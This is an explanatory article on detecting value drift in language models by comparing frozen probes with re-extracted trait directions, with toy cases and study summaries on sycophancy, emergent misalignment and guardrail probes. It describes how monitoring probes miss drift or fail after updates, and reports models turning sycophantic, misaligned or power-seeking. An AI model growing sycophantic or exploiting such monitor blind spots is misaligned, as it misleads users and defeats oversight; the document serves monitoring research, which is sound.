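# Frozen Probes and Re-extracted Directions as Measures of Value Drift in AI Models

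## What are frozen probes and re-extracted directions?

Frozen probes and re-extracted directions are two ways to measure whether further training has changed a language model's traits, using the model's internal activity. Researchers can often measure a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth, along a single direction in the numbers a model computes. A frozen probe is a direction that is found once and then applied unchanged to later versions of the model. A re-extracted direction is found again from scratch for each version.

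Suppose a developer fine-tunes a finished chat model (trains it further on a smaller set of texts) to make it sound warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) covers a case like this. The instructions for rewriting the training replies asked for caring language and validation of the user's feelings, and required every factual detail to stay the same. The fine-tuned models were still less reliable and more sycophantic than before. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in public use, also made it "noticeably more sycophantic", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the company began to roll the update back three days later.

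The developer can test for this from outside by presenting both versions with false claims and counting how often each gives in. Reading the training data may not help much. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that sycophancy can emerge from the aggregate structure of preference data (pairs of replies, with the one raters preferred marked) without any single example being responsible. With access to the weights, the developer can also check whether the model has become more sycophantic inside, meaning that its internal activity on ordinary conversations now lies further toward the sycophantic end of the direction.

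### From a text to a score

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in its training. Checkpoint 0 is the chat model before the warmth training, and checkpoint t is any later copy.

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. The activations discussed here usually come from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). We assume the researcher uses the same layer at every checkpoint, so a difference between two readings cannot come from a change of layer.

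To find a direction for sycophancy, a researcher needs contrastive data, which consists of two sets of prompts or responses meant to differ in one trait. For example, one set might contain replies that give in to a mistaken user, and the other replies that hold firm. The difference-of-means direction is the mean activation over the first set minus the mean over the second. After scaling this direction to length one, the researcher can score any activation by projection, which takes the dot product of the two vectors to measure how far the activation extends along the direction. The class gap is the distance between the two sets' mean projections.

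The AUC is a common measure of how well such scores separate the two sets. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a probe gives three sycophantic replies the scores 5, 6 and 9, and three honest ones 1, 4 and 7, the sycophantic reply scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairings, for an AUC of 0.78. Adding 10 to all six scores leaves the AUC unchanged, but an alarm set to go off above 4.5 now goes off for every reply. This also happens with real monitors. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), refitting a probe after a model update changed its AUC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old threshold did not give the intended false-alarm rate.

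### How the persona-vector pipeline finds a direction

Most later work on character traits follows the method in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, July 2025), which starts from a written description of the trait. A strong language model turns the description into five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric, according to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026). A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation. For sycophancy, one prompt in a pair would tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and the other would tell it to stay truthful when the truth is unwelcome.

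Half of the questions are for extraction and the rest are for evaluation. The model under study answers each extraction question ten times under each system prompt. With twenty extraction questions and five prompts per side, this produces 1,000 responses under the sycophantic prompts and 1,000 under the honest prompts.

Models do not always follow a system prompt, so another language model, the judge, scores each response for the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which runs a smaller version of the pipeline, kept responses to the trait-inducing prompts only if they scored above 50 out of 100, and responses to the opposed prompts only if they scored below 50. Without this filter, failed role-play stays in the average. When Kocielnik and colleagues left the filter out of their own simplified version, the direction was computed partly from replies in which the model declined the role and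 remarked that an AI has no personal experiences. The judge also makes errors. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that human raters agreed with their judge in 91% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a response scored under 20 with one scored over 70, so the figure does not measure agreement on responses near the cut-off.

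The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each surviving response, excluding the system prompt and the question, to get one vector per response. The researcher then averages these vectors separately for the sycophantic and honest responses, and subtracts the honest average from the sycophantic one to get the persona vector.

The subtraction makes the method useful but also causes most of its problems. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, on paired data, it cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, so the topics of the questions drop out. Every other consistent difference between the two sides remains, whether or not it is wanted. Kocielnik and colleagues built a persona vector for risk-taking from twelve stock questions, three of which concerned planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. The risk-seeking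 replies were unplanned and spontaneous and the cautious ones were organised, so the texts contrasted conscientiousness as well as appetite for risk.

Many probes come from logistic regression instead, which fits a weight for each entry of the activation vector, plus an offset, so that the weighted sum predicts which set an example belongs to. The mean difference points from the centre of one set's activations to the centre of the other's. The classifier's direction tilts away from that line because it gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each set. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the relation for an idealised case in which both sets are bell-shaped and have the same covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much the activations vary, and vary together, within a set. If v is the mean difference, the best classifier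 lies along Σ⁻¹v. For example, if v = (2, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 0.25, the classifier points along (0.5, 4), about 56 degrees away from v.

Real directions can lie much closer together. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, but 0.80 for honesty in one of them, where the classes overlapped more. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Marks and Tegmark, gives a reason to prefer the simple subtraction. The subtraction method classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and its directions had more causal influence on the models' outputs. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States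 Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, likewise used logistic probes to check that two classes were separable and then built their directions from the class means.

### The two readings in one notation

Write h_t(x) for the activation of checkpoint t on a text x. Let m_t⁺ and m_t⁻ be the mean activations of checkpoint t over the two contrastive sets. Then

v_t = m_t⁺ − m_t⁻

w_t = v_t / ‖v_t‖

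where ‖v_t‖ is the length of v_t, so that w_t has length one. The two measurements of a text x are

frozen reading: w_0 · h_t(x)

re-extracted reading: w_t · h_t(x)

The frozen reading projects the fine-tuned model's activation onto w_0, the direction from before the warmth training, and the re-extracted reading projects it onto w_t, the direction from after it. Suppose w_0 = (1, 0), w_t = (0.8, 0.6), and the activation on some ordinary conversation is (3, 4). The frozen reading is then 3 and the re-extracted reading is 4.8. Both are correct, but the first measures the activation along the old sycophancy direction and the second along the new one. The class gap at checkpoint t also depends on the direction. It is w_0 · v_t along the frozen direction and ‖v_t‖ along the re-extracted one.

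Freezing a trained classifier means keeping more than its direction. Tsatsos fitted logistic probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied each to two later models trained from the same base: a reasoning model from DeepSeek and the base developer's own chat model. Each probe kept its weights and offset, along with the base model's mean and standard deviation for every coordinate, because Tsatsos had used those values to rescale the inputs during fitting. For comparison, Tsatsos trained a new probe on each later model with the same prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used re-extraction, deriving persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. Checkpoints this early do not follow system prompts, so the researchers had the model continue stories about a character called Alex, who was a compulsive pleaser in one version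 and a man who "prides himself on intellectual honesty" in the other.

Using a frozen probe takes less work than re-extracting the direction, because it needs no labelled data after checkpoint 0. The choice of method can change the result. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the performance of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over one training run, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.

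### Three choices that papers often leave unstated

Two papers that report a re-extracted sycophancy direction can have measured rather different things, because the formulas do not specify where the texts, activations and labels come from.

The texts may be fixed, or each checkpoint may write its own. If they are fixed, any change in v_t comes from how the checkpoint processes the same words. If each checkpoint writes its own, the words change too, and the contrast may no longer mean the same thing. A researcher can also save the responses that checkpoint 0 wrote and run them through all later checkpoints. These are fixed texts even though a model wrote them.

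The activations may come from the prompt or from the response. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed three versions of each vector, using the average over the prompt tokens, the last prompt token, and the average over the response tokens. It used the response average in its experiments. An activation at the end of the prompt precedes any answer, so it can only reflect how the model has interpreted the request and what it is about to do. An activation from the response also reflects the text already written, so a model processing a flattering reply may represent flattery whether or not it would have written that reply itself.

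The label may describe the text or the model's behaviour. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones in similar words. Those labels describe the request and don't depend on the model's response. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) labelled behaviour in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had a user make a false claim or state a strong opinion, then push back against the assistant's first answer. A judge recorded whether the model under study gave in. A prompt's behavioural label can change from one checkpoint to the next.

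The two kinds of label give very different directions for harmfulness and refusal, where they are easiest to confuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the open-weight model GPT-OSS. A probe for harmful requests could therefore give steady readings while the model's willingness to refuse them collapsed.

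These choices combine freely, as the set-ups of five works show.

| Work | Texts | Activations | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The model under study writes the responses | Average over response tokens | Behaviour under instruction, with a judge's check |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Each checkpoint writes its own continuations | Average over generated tokens | Behaviour under a character description, with a judge's check |
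| Tsatsos | Fixed prompts | Average over the last eight prompt tokens | The request: safe or unsafe |
| Baez and colleagues | Fixed user messages; the model writes the final reply | The token that ends the final reply | Behaviour: gave in or held firm |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, "own choices" | Fixed set-ups of a card game | The token where the model decides | Behaviour: how many cards the model would turn |

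### Value drift and its proxy

Value drift is a lasting change in what a model is disposed to favour or do, so it excludes the effect of a prompt, which ends with the conversation. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) similarly treats disposition drift as any change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Researchers can measure drift without examining a model's internals. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how the probability that a model expresses each stance on topics such as immigration changes between two checkpoints. For a trait, the corresponding measure is trait expression, which is how strongly the trait shows in the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts that do not ask for it.

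A trait direction is an imperfect proxy for all this, and sometimes a poor one. Kocielnik and colleagues tested directions for risk-taking by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and observing what changes. Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person, including the simplified persona vector, moved the models' questionnaire answers clearly further than random directions did in 31 of 40 tests, but moved their actual choices in gambling tasks clearly further in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices had a clear effect on behaviour in all 16 tests and a weak, inconsistent effect on questionnaire answers. These results are a reason for caution, but a direction that steers behaviour poorly may still measure a trait reasonably well, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects a concept is generally not the one that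 best changes it.

A single trait name can also cover more than one direction. Baez and colleagues extracted separate directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who watched only the factual direction in the Llama model could miss a drift toward echoing users' opinions.

However, internal readings can show changes that a model's answers do not. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful examples. Internal trait readings changed steadily with that share, but the answers did not change until it reached 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers also changed with the share of harmful examples.

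## Which kinds of change does each measurement detect?

Further training can move a model's activations in many ways, and each measurement responds to only some of them. A made-up model whose activations have two coordinates instead of 4,096 is enough to show which. Suppose a researcher follows three averages through the warmth training: the mean activation under prompts that elicit sycophancy, the mean under prompts that suppress it, and the mean on neutral prompts, which are ordinary requests that do not mention the trait. At checkpoint 0 they are

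eliciting mean: m_0⁺ = (4, 0)

suppressing mean: m_0⁻ = (0, 0)

neutral mean: n_0 = (0.5, 0)

The separating vector v_0 is (4, 0), so the class gap is 4 and the unit direction w_0 is (1, 0). The frozen reading of any activation is therefore its first coordinate, which is 0.5 for the neutral mean. The second coordinate stands for whatever else the model represents.

A reading of 0.5 means little by itself, because activations have no natural unit. The relative position turns it into a fraction of the class gap, counted from the suppressing mean:

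r_t = w_t · (n_t − m_t⁻) / ‖v_t‖

At the start this is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, so the model's activity on ordinary prompts is one eighth of the way from suppressed to elicited sycophancy.

### Neutral prompts move, or everything moves

In case A, training leaves both contrastive means in place and moves the neutral mean to (2, 0). The model still responds as before to instructions to flatter or to be honest, but its activity on ordinary prompts now lies halfway between the two contrastive means. The frozen reading rises from 0.5 to 2, and the relative position from 0.125 to 0.5. The re-extracted direction does not change, so a researcher who compared only the directions would miss the shift.

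In case B, training adds (1.5, 0) to every activation. The neutral mean again moves to (2, 0), and the frozen reading is again 2. But the contrastive means also move, to (5.5, 0) and (1.5, 0). The separating vector is still (4, 0), and the relative position is (2 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.125, the same as at the start.

As long as the direction has not rotated, the frozen reading of the neutral mean is a sum of two parts:

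frozen neutral reading = frozen reading of the suppressing mean + relative position × class gap

In case A this gives 2 = 0 + 0.5 × 4, and in case B it gives 2 = 1.5 + 0.125 × 4. Real training can combine the two, for example 2 = 0.8 + 0.3 × 4. The frozen reading of neutral prompts gives only the total. To find the parts, the researcher also has to run the contrastive data through the new checkpoint, which loses some of the convenience of a frozen probe.

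*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the total to monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics too. The method extracts directions for seven traits, including sycophancy and harmlessness, from the starting model only. Every ten training steps, it averages the activation at the last input token over 115 neutral prompts, projects the average onto each direction, and subtracts the starting value.

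In the Llama and Gemma models, the readings drifted in the same direction after training on ordinary maths problems as after training on bad medical advice, and only the size of the drift differed. The size did not reliably indicate misaligned behaviour either. Two Llama runs drifted almost equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Nghiem and colleagues addressed this by using all seven readings together and calibrating them against judged behaviour. A single frozen reading is not calibrated this way, so a rise in it shows only that the model's activations on neutral prompts have moved along the old direction.

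### Why a common shift cancels

The result in case B holds for any shift, in any number of dimensions. Suppose training adds the same vector c to every activation, so that h_t(x) = h_0(x) + c for every text x. Each mean then moves by c as well, and

v_t = (m_0⁺ + c) − (m_0⁻ + c) = m_0⁺ − m_0⁻ = v_0

The subtraction cancels the shift, whatever its size or direction, so no statistic computed from v_t alone, such as its length or its cosine with v_0, can detect the shift. The re-extracted reading of a single text still changes, because it is the projection of the shifted activation onto w_t. In case B, the neutral mean has a re-extracted reading of 2, the same as its frozen reading.

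Real training rarely adds exactly the same vector to the activations on every text. If it adds D(x) to the activation on text x, then v_t differs from v_0 by the average of D over the eliciting set minus its average over the suppressing set. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, makes this point about quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. The part of the change shared by all prompts cancels, and the part that varies between prompts makes the estimated direction noisier.

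The frozen reading changes by w_0 · c, the component of the shift along the old direction. A shift of (0, 3) in the example would leave the frozen reading at 0.5 and the re-extracted direction at (1, 0), so both measurements would miss it. Most of a real shift can be perpendicular to the old direction in this way. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measures how far short fine-tunes of Mistral-7B moved the mean activation on harmless prompts, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. After 25 steps on safety data, the mean had moved 51 units, but the cosine between this shift and the probe's direction was only 0.04, so it moved about 2 units along the probe. After 25 steps on general instructions, it had moved 29 units, almost none of them along the probe. A small component of a large shift can still have a large effect. The probe's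 threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and at the worst layer, the safety training raised that rate to 21 times its target and the general training to 1.6 times.

### Why a common shift is ambiguous

Case B has two possible explanations. In the first, the fine-tuned model has changed in a way unrelated to sycophancy, such as in tone or format, and that change happens to lie partly along the old direction. The shift is then an offset that should be subtracted, and the relative position correctly stays at 0.125. In the second, the model has become more sycophantic everywhere, including under the prompts that tell it to stay truthful. The suppressing mean has moved because suppression no longer works as well. The relative position stays at 0.125 only because both of its reference points have moved with the trait, so the frozen reading of 2 is the better measure of the change.

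There is evidence that training can add a broad offset to a model's activations, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on narrow topics, averaging the difference in their activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training. Adding this average difference to a model's activations made it write about the training topic. For instance, a model trained on false facts about cake baking produced recipe language when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. A model trained for warmth could carry a similar offset for caring language, and a sycophancy direction that overlapped with caring language would register it.

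But a shift shared across inputs can also be the behavioural change itself. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose risky or safe options, using a small add-on to one layer's weights. They compared the vectors the add-on contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and almost all pairs lay along the same line. When they trained a single constant vector instead of the add-on, the model identified its own attitude to risk at least as well.

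If that vector had the same size and sign on both contrastive sets, a risk direction re-extracted at that layer would not change, even though training had changed the model's choices. Some of the change might be visible at later layers, because they need not transform the vector the same way for every prompt.

A sycophancy experiment suggests that checking which way the shift points is not a reliable way to settle the matter. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong option, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B". They took the average difference between a fine-tuned Llama model and its base model on questions without hints, and added it to the base model at one early layer. The base model then chose the hinted option on 87% of the hinted questions, compared with 18% when a random vector was added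 and 78% for the fine-tuned model. It also answered questions without hints less accurately than the fine-tuned model, so adding the vector did not fully reproduce the fine-tuned model's behavior. The same average difference computed on generic prompts had a cosine of about 0.70 with the first vector, which is a close match in thousands of dimensions, but adding it produced the hinted answer only 28% of the time.

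When both contrastive means and the neutral mean move together along the frozen direction, we can't tell from either measurement whether the trait has grown. To find out, we need evidence from behaviour or from interventions on the model.

### Rotation and length

In case C, training rotates every activation by 60 degrees about the origin. The eliciting mean moves to (2, 3.46), the neutral mean moves to (0.25, 0.43), and the suppressing mean stays at (0, 0). The rotation preserves the distances between the means, so the separating vector still has length 4 and the relative position is still 0.125. Along the frozen direction, however, the class gap falls from 4 to 2 and the neutral reading falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A researcher with only the frozen readings might report that sycophancy had fallen by half.

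Re-extraction makes the cause clearer, because the cosine between v_t and v_0 is 0.5. The frozen gap follows from that cosine and the length of v_t. By the definition of the dot product,

w_0 · v_t = ‖v_t‖ cos θ_t

where θ_t is the angle between v_t and v_0. In words, the frozen class gap equals the length of the new separating vector times its cosine with the old one. In case C this is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the frozen probe is a trained classifier, the same formula holds with the angle measured from the classifier's direction.

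The identity shows why a frozen gap cannot be read as an angle. In case D, the activations rotate by 60 degrees and double in length, which moves the eliciting mean to (4, 6.93) and the neutral mean to (0.5, 0.87). The separating vector now has length 7, so the frozen gap is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, the same as at the start. The frozen neutral reading is also still 0.5. The frozen probe's mean readings are therefore unchanged, although the cosine is as low as in case C.

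Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the overall scale of activations varied substantially over pretraining, so they expressed the strength of their steering as a fraction of the local activation length. A comparison of raw class gaps between two pretraining checkpoints would therefore also reflect any difference in scale.

Tsatsos reports a real case close to a mild version of D. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. If nothing else had changed, and the two classes were round clouds of equal spread, a frozen probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation that the successor's own probe achieves, where θ is the angle of rotation. For the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, that share would be 82% to 86%. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. Real classes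 are not round clouds, so some mismatch is expected. The successors' own probes also separated the classes slightly better than the base models' probes had, which offset part of the loss from rotation. Across both kinds of successor, the AUC of the frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

The identity holds only if the length, the angle and the frozen gap are computed in the same coordinates. This matters in practice because a few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values and can dominate a cosine. In one model family, Tsatsos got raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts, and therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions.

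A model can also keep a distinction after the direction that represents it has rotated a long way. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. Averaged over the 28 layers, the cosine between the old and new mean-difference directions was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. Yet probes fitted separately to each model had an AUC of 1.00 at the best layer. The two sets were easy to tell apart, and a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.99. An AUC at its ceiling is also weak evidence about whether the gap between the sets shrank or grew. Still, the result fits a rotation much better than a loss of information.

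If a refitted probe also gets worse, rotation cannot be the whole explanation. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting recovered about half of what the frozen probe had lost. According to the paper, the two numbers should not be read as a split between rotation and lost information. The recovered half shows that the old direction had become a poor fit, but the remaining loss could have several causes. For example, the information may still be present in a form a linear probe cannot use.

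### When the eliciting prompts produce refusals

In the previous cases, the contrastive data still elicit the same contrast at checkpoint t. In case E they do not, because the model now refuses when a system prompt tells it to be sycophantic. Refusals lie along the second axis, so the eliciting mean becomes (0, 4), while the suppressing and neutral means stay at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0).

The separating vector is now (0, 4), so its cosine with v_0 and the frozen gap are both 0. This new direction separates refusals from honest answers, and it is called "sycophancy" only because the same prompts and code produced it. The model's representation of sycophancy may not have moved at all, even though the measurements look like a 90-degree rotation. The example puts refusal at an exact right angle for simplicity, but the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS are fairly close to perpendicular.

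The neutral mean is some evidence of whether the activations rotated or the model grew more cautious, but the means cannot settle the question. If all activations had rotated by 90 degrees, the neutral mean would have moved to (0, 0.5) and the relative position would have stayed at 0.125. In case E, the neutral mean does not move and the relative position drops to 0. However, a model that has grown more cautious in general might also hedge a little on neutral prompts. That would put its neutral mean at (0, 0.5) and match the full rotation in every reading. A rotation that affected strongly sycophantic text but not ordinary text would match case E in every reading.

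The responses might reveal a problem with the re-extracted direction. If the researcher runs the judge again at checkpoint t, it will reject refusals, so a low share of passing responses is a useful warning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues plotted this share for each checkpoint and marked the checkpoints where the outputs failed to express the trait and no vector could be built. A pipeline that reads the activation at the last prompt token may have no responses to judge, so it would return a direction without any warning.

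### What a mean, a threshold and an AUC register

So far the example has used only means, but researchers usually report how well a probe classifies. To compare the two, suppose that individual activations scatter around each mean in a bell shape, with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. The separation d′ is the class gap divided by this spread, which is 4 / 2 = 2 at the start. For bell-shaped scores of equal spread, Tsatsos gives

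AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The frozen probe therefore starts with an AUC of 0.92. With a threshold at 2, halfway between the contrastive means, it flags 84% of the eliciting set and 16% of the suppressing set.

The common shift in case B leaves the AUC at 0.92, but the same threshold now flags 96% of the eliciting set and 40% of the suppressing set. The rotation in case C halves the gap, which lowers the AUC to 0.76. The threshold still flags 16% of the suppressing set, but the share of the eliciting set it flags drops to 50%.

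The two failures need different repairs. Moving the threshold up by 1.5 fully restores the probe's accuracy in case B. In case C, moving it to the new midpoint raises accuracy only from 67% to 69%, because too little of the separation lies along the old direction. Varshney found the same pattern in simulated scores. A large shift left the AUC unchanged at 0.80 but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal had weakened, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%.

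*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports large effects of this kind in released models. Between Mistral-7B's base model and its instruction-tuned version, the share of harmless prompts flagged by a frozen probe for harmful prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the probe's AUC fell by just 0.0058. A later update of the instruction-tuned model had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 74% to 37%, again with little change in AUC. Scores can also fall below a threshold during a single training run. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe's mean score fell on both harmful and benign completions until it no longer flagged the harmful ones, although the two classes were still separable.

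A pure shift is a simplification, though. The guardrail study tested whether the new false-alarm rates could be reproduced from the old scores by correcting either the mean alone or both the mean and the spread. In 22 measurements, the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. Correcting the mean alone gave a rate within a factor of 1.5 of the new one in 9 of these, and correcting both did so in 17.

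The frozen AUC in case D also depends on the spread. It stays at 0.92 if the spread stays at 2. If the activations double in every respect, the spread becomes 4 and the frozen AUC falls to 0.76, even though none of the frozen means has changed.

Case A is the one most likely to mislead a researcher who relies on classification scores. Neither contrastive set has moved, so the AUC, hit rate and false-alarm rate are unchanged. These scores are evidence that the probe still works, but they miss the model's drift because it is in the neutral prompts, which the test leaves out. At the threshold of 2, the probe now flags 50% of neutral prompts, up from 23%.

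The table lists the readings for each change, with the spread held at 2. It also includes the shift of (0, 3), which does not change any of the readings.

| Change | Frozen neutral reading | Frozen class gap | Length of v_t | Cosine of v_t with v_0 | Relative position | Frozen AUC | Flagged at threshold 2: eliciting / suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 84% / 16% |
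| A: only the neutral mean moves | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 84% / 16% |
| B: everything shifts by (1.5, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 96% / 40% |
| Everything shifts by (0, 3) | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 84% / 16% |
| C: everything rotates by 60° | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.76 | 50% / 16% |
| D: 60° rotation and doubled length | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 84% / 16% |
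| E: eliciting prompts produce refusals | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 16% / 16% |

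## Does movement along a frozen direction track how strongly a trait is expressed?

A frozen reading can rise on neutral prompts even if the trait hasn't grown stronger, as in the broad shift of case B. To find out how often this happens, researchers fine-tune many models on different data, measure how far each has moved along the frozen direction, and check whether the models that moved furthest also express the trait most.

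Papers call this movement the shift or the drift. With n_t again standing for the mean activation of checkpoint t on a fixed set of ordinary prompts, the shift is

s_t = w_0 · (n_t − n_0)

In cases A and B it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The shift could plausibly track expression. If warmth training makes the model treat ordinary prompts as if a system prompt had told it to flatter, its activations should move roughly along the sycophancy vector, which comes from contrasting such system prompts with others.

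### Shifts and judged traits across many runs

Chen and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced persona vectors. They fine-tuned models on datasets that included maths problems with wrong solutions, at two levels of severity, and the wrong maths made models more "evil". *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shift along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much the fine-tuned model expressed the trait.

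A strong correlation for the target trait is hard to interpret without the correlations for other traits, because trait directions overlap. In the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, the directions for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence had positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with the directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility. A model that became more power-seeking but no more sycophantic would therefore still move along the sycophancy direction.

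Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared several traits in one model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness, with correct answers as a control. None of the training answers were harmful, but when the model was trained on wrong maths answers, the share of its answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

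Each fine-tuned model then answered 50 neutral questions, and the researchers projected its activations onto eight fixed persona vectors. The activations shifted most along the dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism vectors. Both the shifts and misalignment increased as the training data became more incorrect. This is reasonable evidence that the frozen directions track trait expression, since these three traits fit a model trained to assert falsehoods. However, each model wrote its own answers, so part of the shift may come from the different words in those answers.

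The support is weaker when researchers use the vectors to predict which of two similar datasets causes more misalignment. The same researchers taught the model false versions of recent news in two ways. One dataset came from instructions to assert the false fact, and the other described a world in which the fact was true. The first caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. But when the researchers ran both datasets through the original model and projected the activations onto the persona vectors, the two scored about the same on every trait. This test applied the vectors to the training data, not to the fine-tuned models, so the models themselves may still have shifted differently.

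### Seven readings that mostly move together

In the trait-space monitoring study, Nghiem and colleagues tested frozen readings on many more runs. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added to them. They used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, a mixture containing some harmful requests with compliant answers, bad medical advice, and ordinary maths as a benign control. They used three more for testing: number sequences with negative associations, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong professional advice. Three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset gave 84 runs.

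For each checkpoint, the seven shifts form a drift vector. The researchers divided this vector by the length of the original model's mean activation, because that length varied about eightyfold between models. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the seven shifts along which the runs differed most. This combination, the shared axis, explained 78.6% of the variance across the calibration runs. Movement along it mainly meant lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. When the researchers computed an axis for each model separately, its cosine with the shared axis ranged from 0.81 in Qwen to 0.96 in Gemma.

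Overlap between the trait directions could by itself produce a dominant axis, but after a correction for that overlap, one axis still explained between 67% and 98% of the variance within each model. A developer who sees the sycophancy reading rise in such a model should therefore check whether the other six readings have risen or fallen with it. The paper treats the seven directions as a joint coordinate system and does not claim that each one isolates a behaviour.

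The researchers tested whether drift could identify dangerous checkpoints, which they defined as those with more than 6% of scored answers misaligned. Within each model, dangerous runs drifted further along the main axis than benign ones. In Mistral and Qwen, they also drifted in a somewhat different direction. A detector that used only the distance along the main axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints in the test datasets. One that used all seven shifts missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints.

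Detectors built on the seven traits missed fewer dangerous checkpoints than those built on random directions, which missed 43.9%, or on seven unrelated traits, such as formality and humour, which missed 36.9%. But the full detector gave little early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

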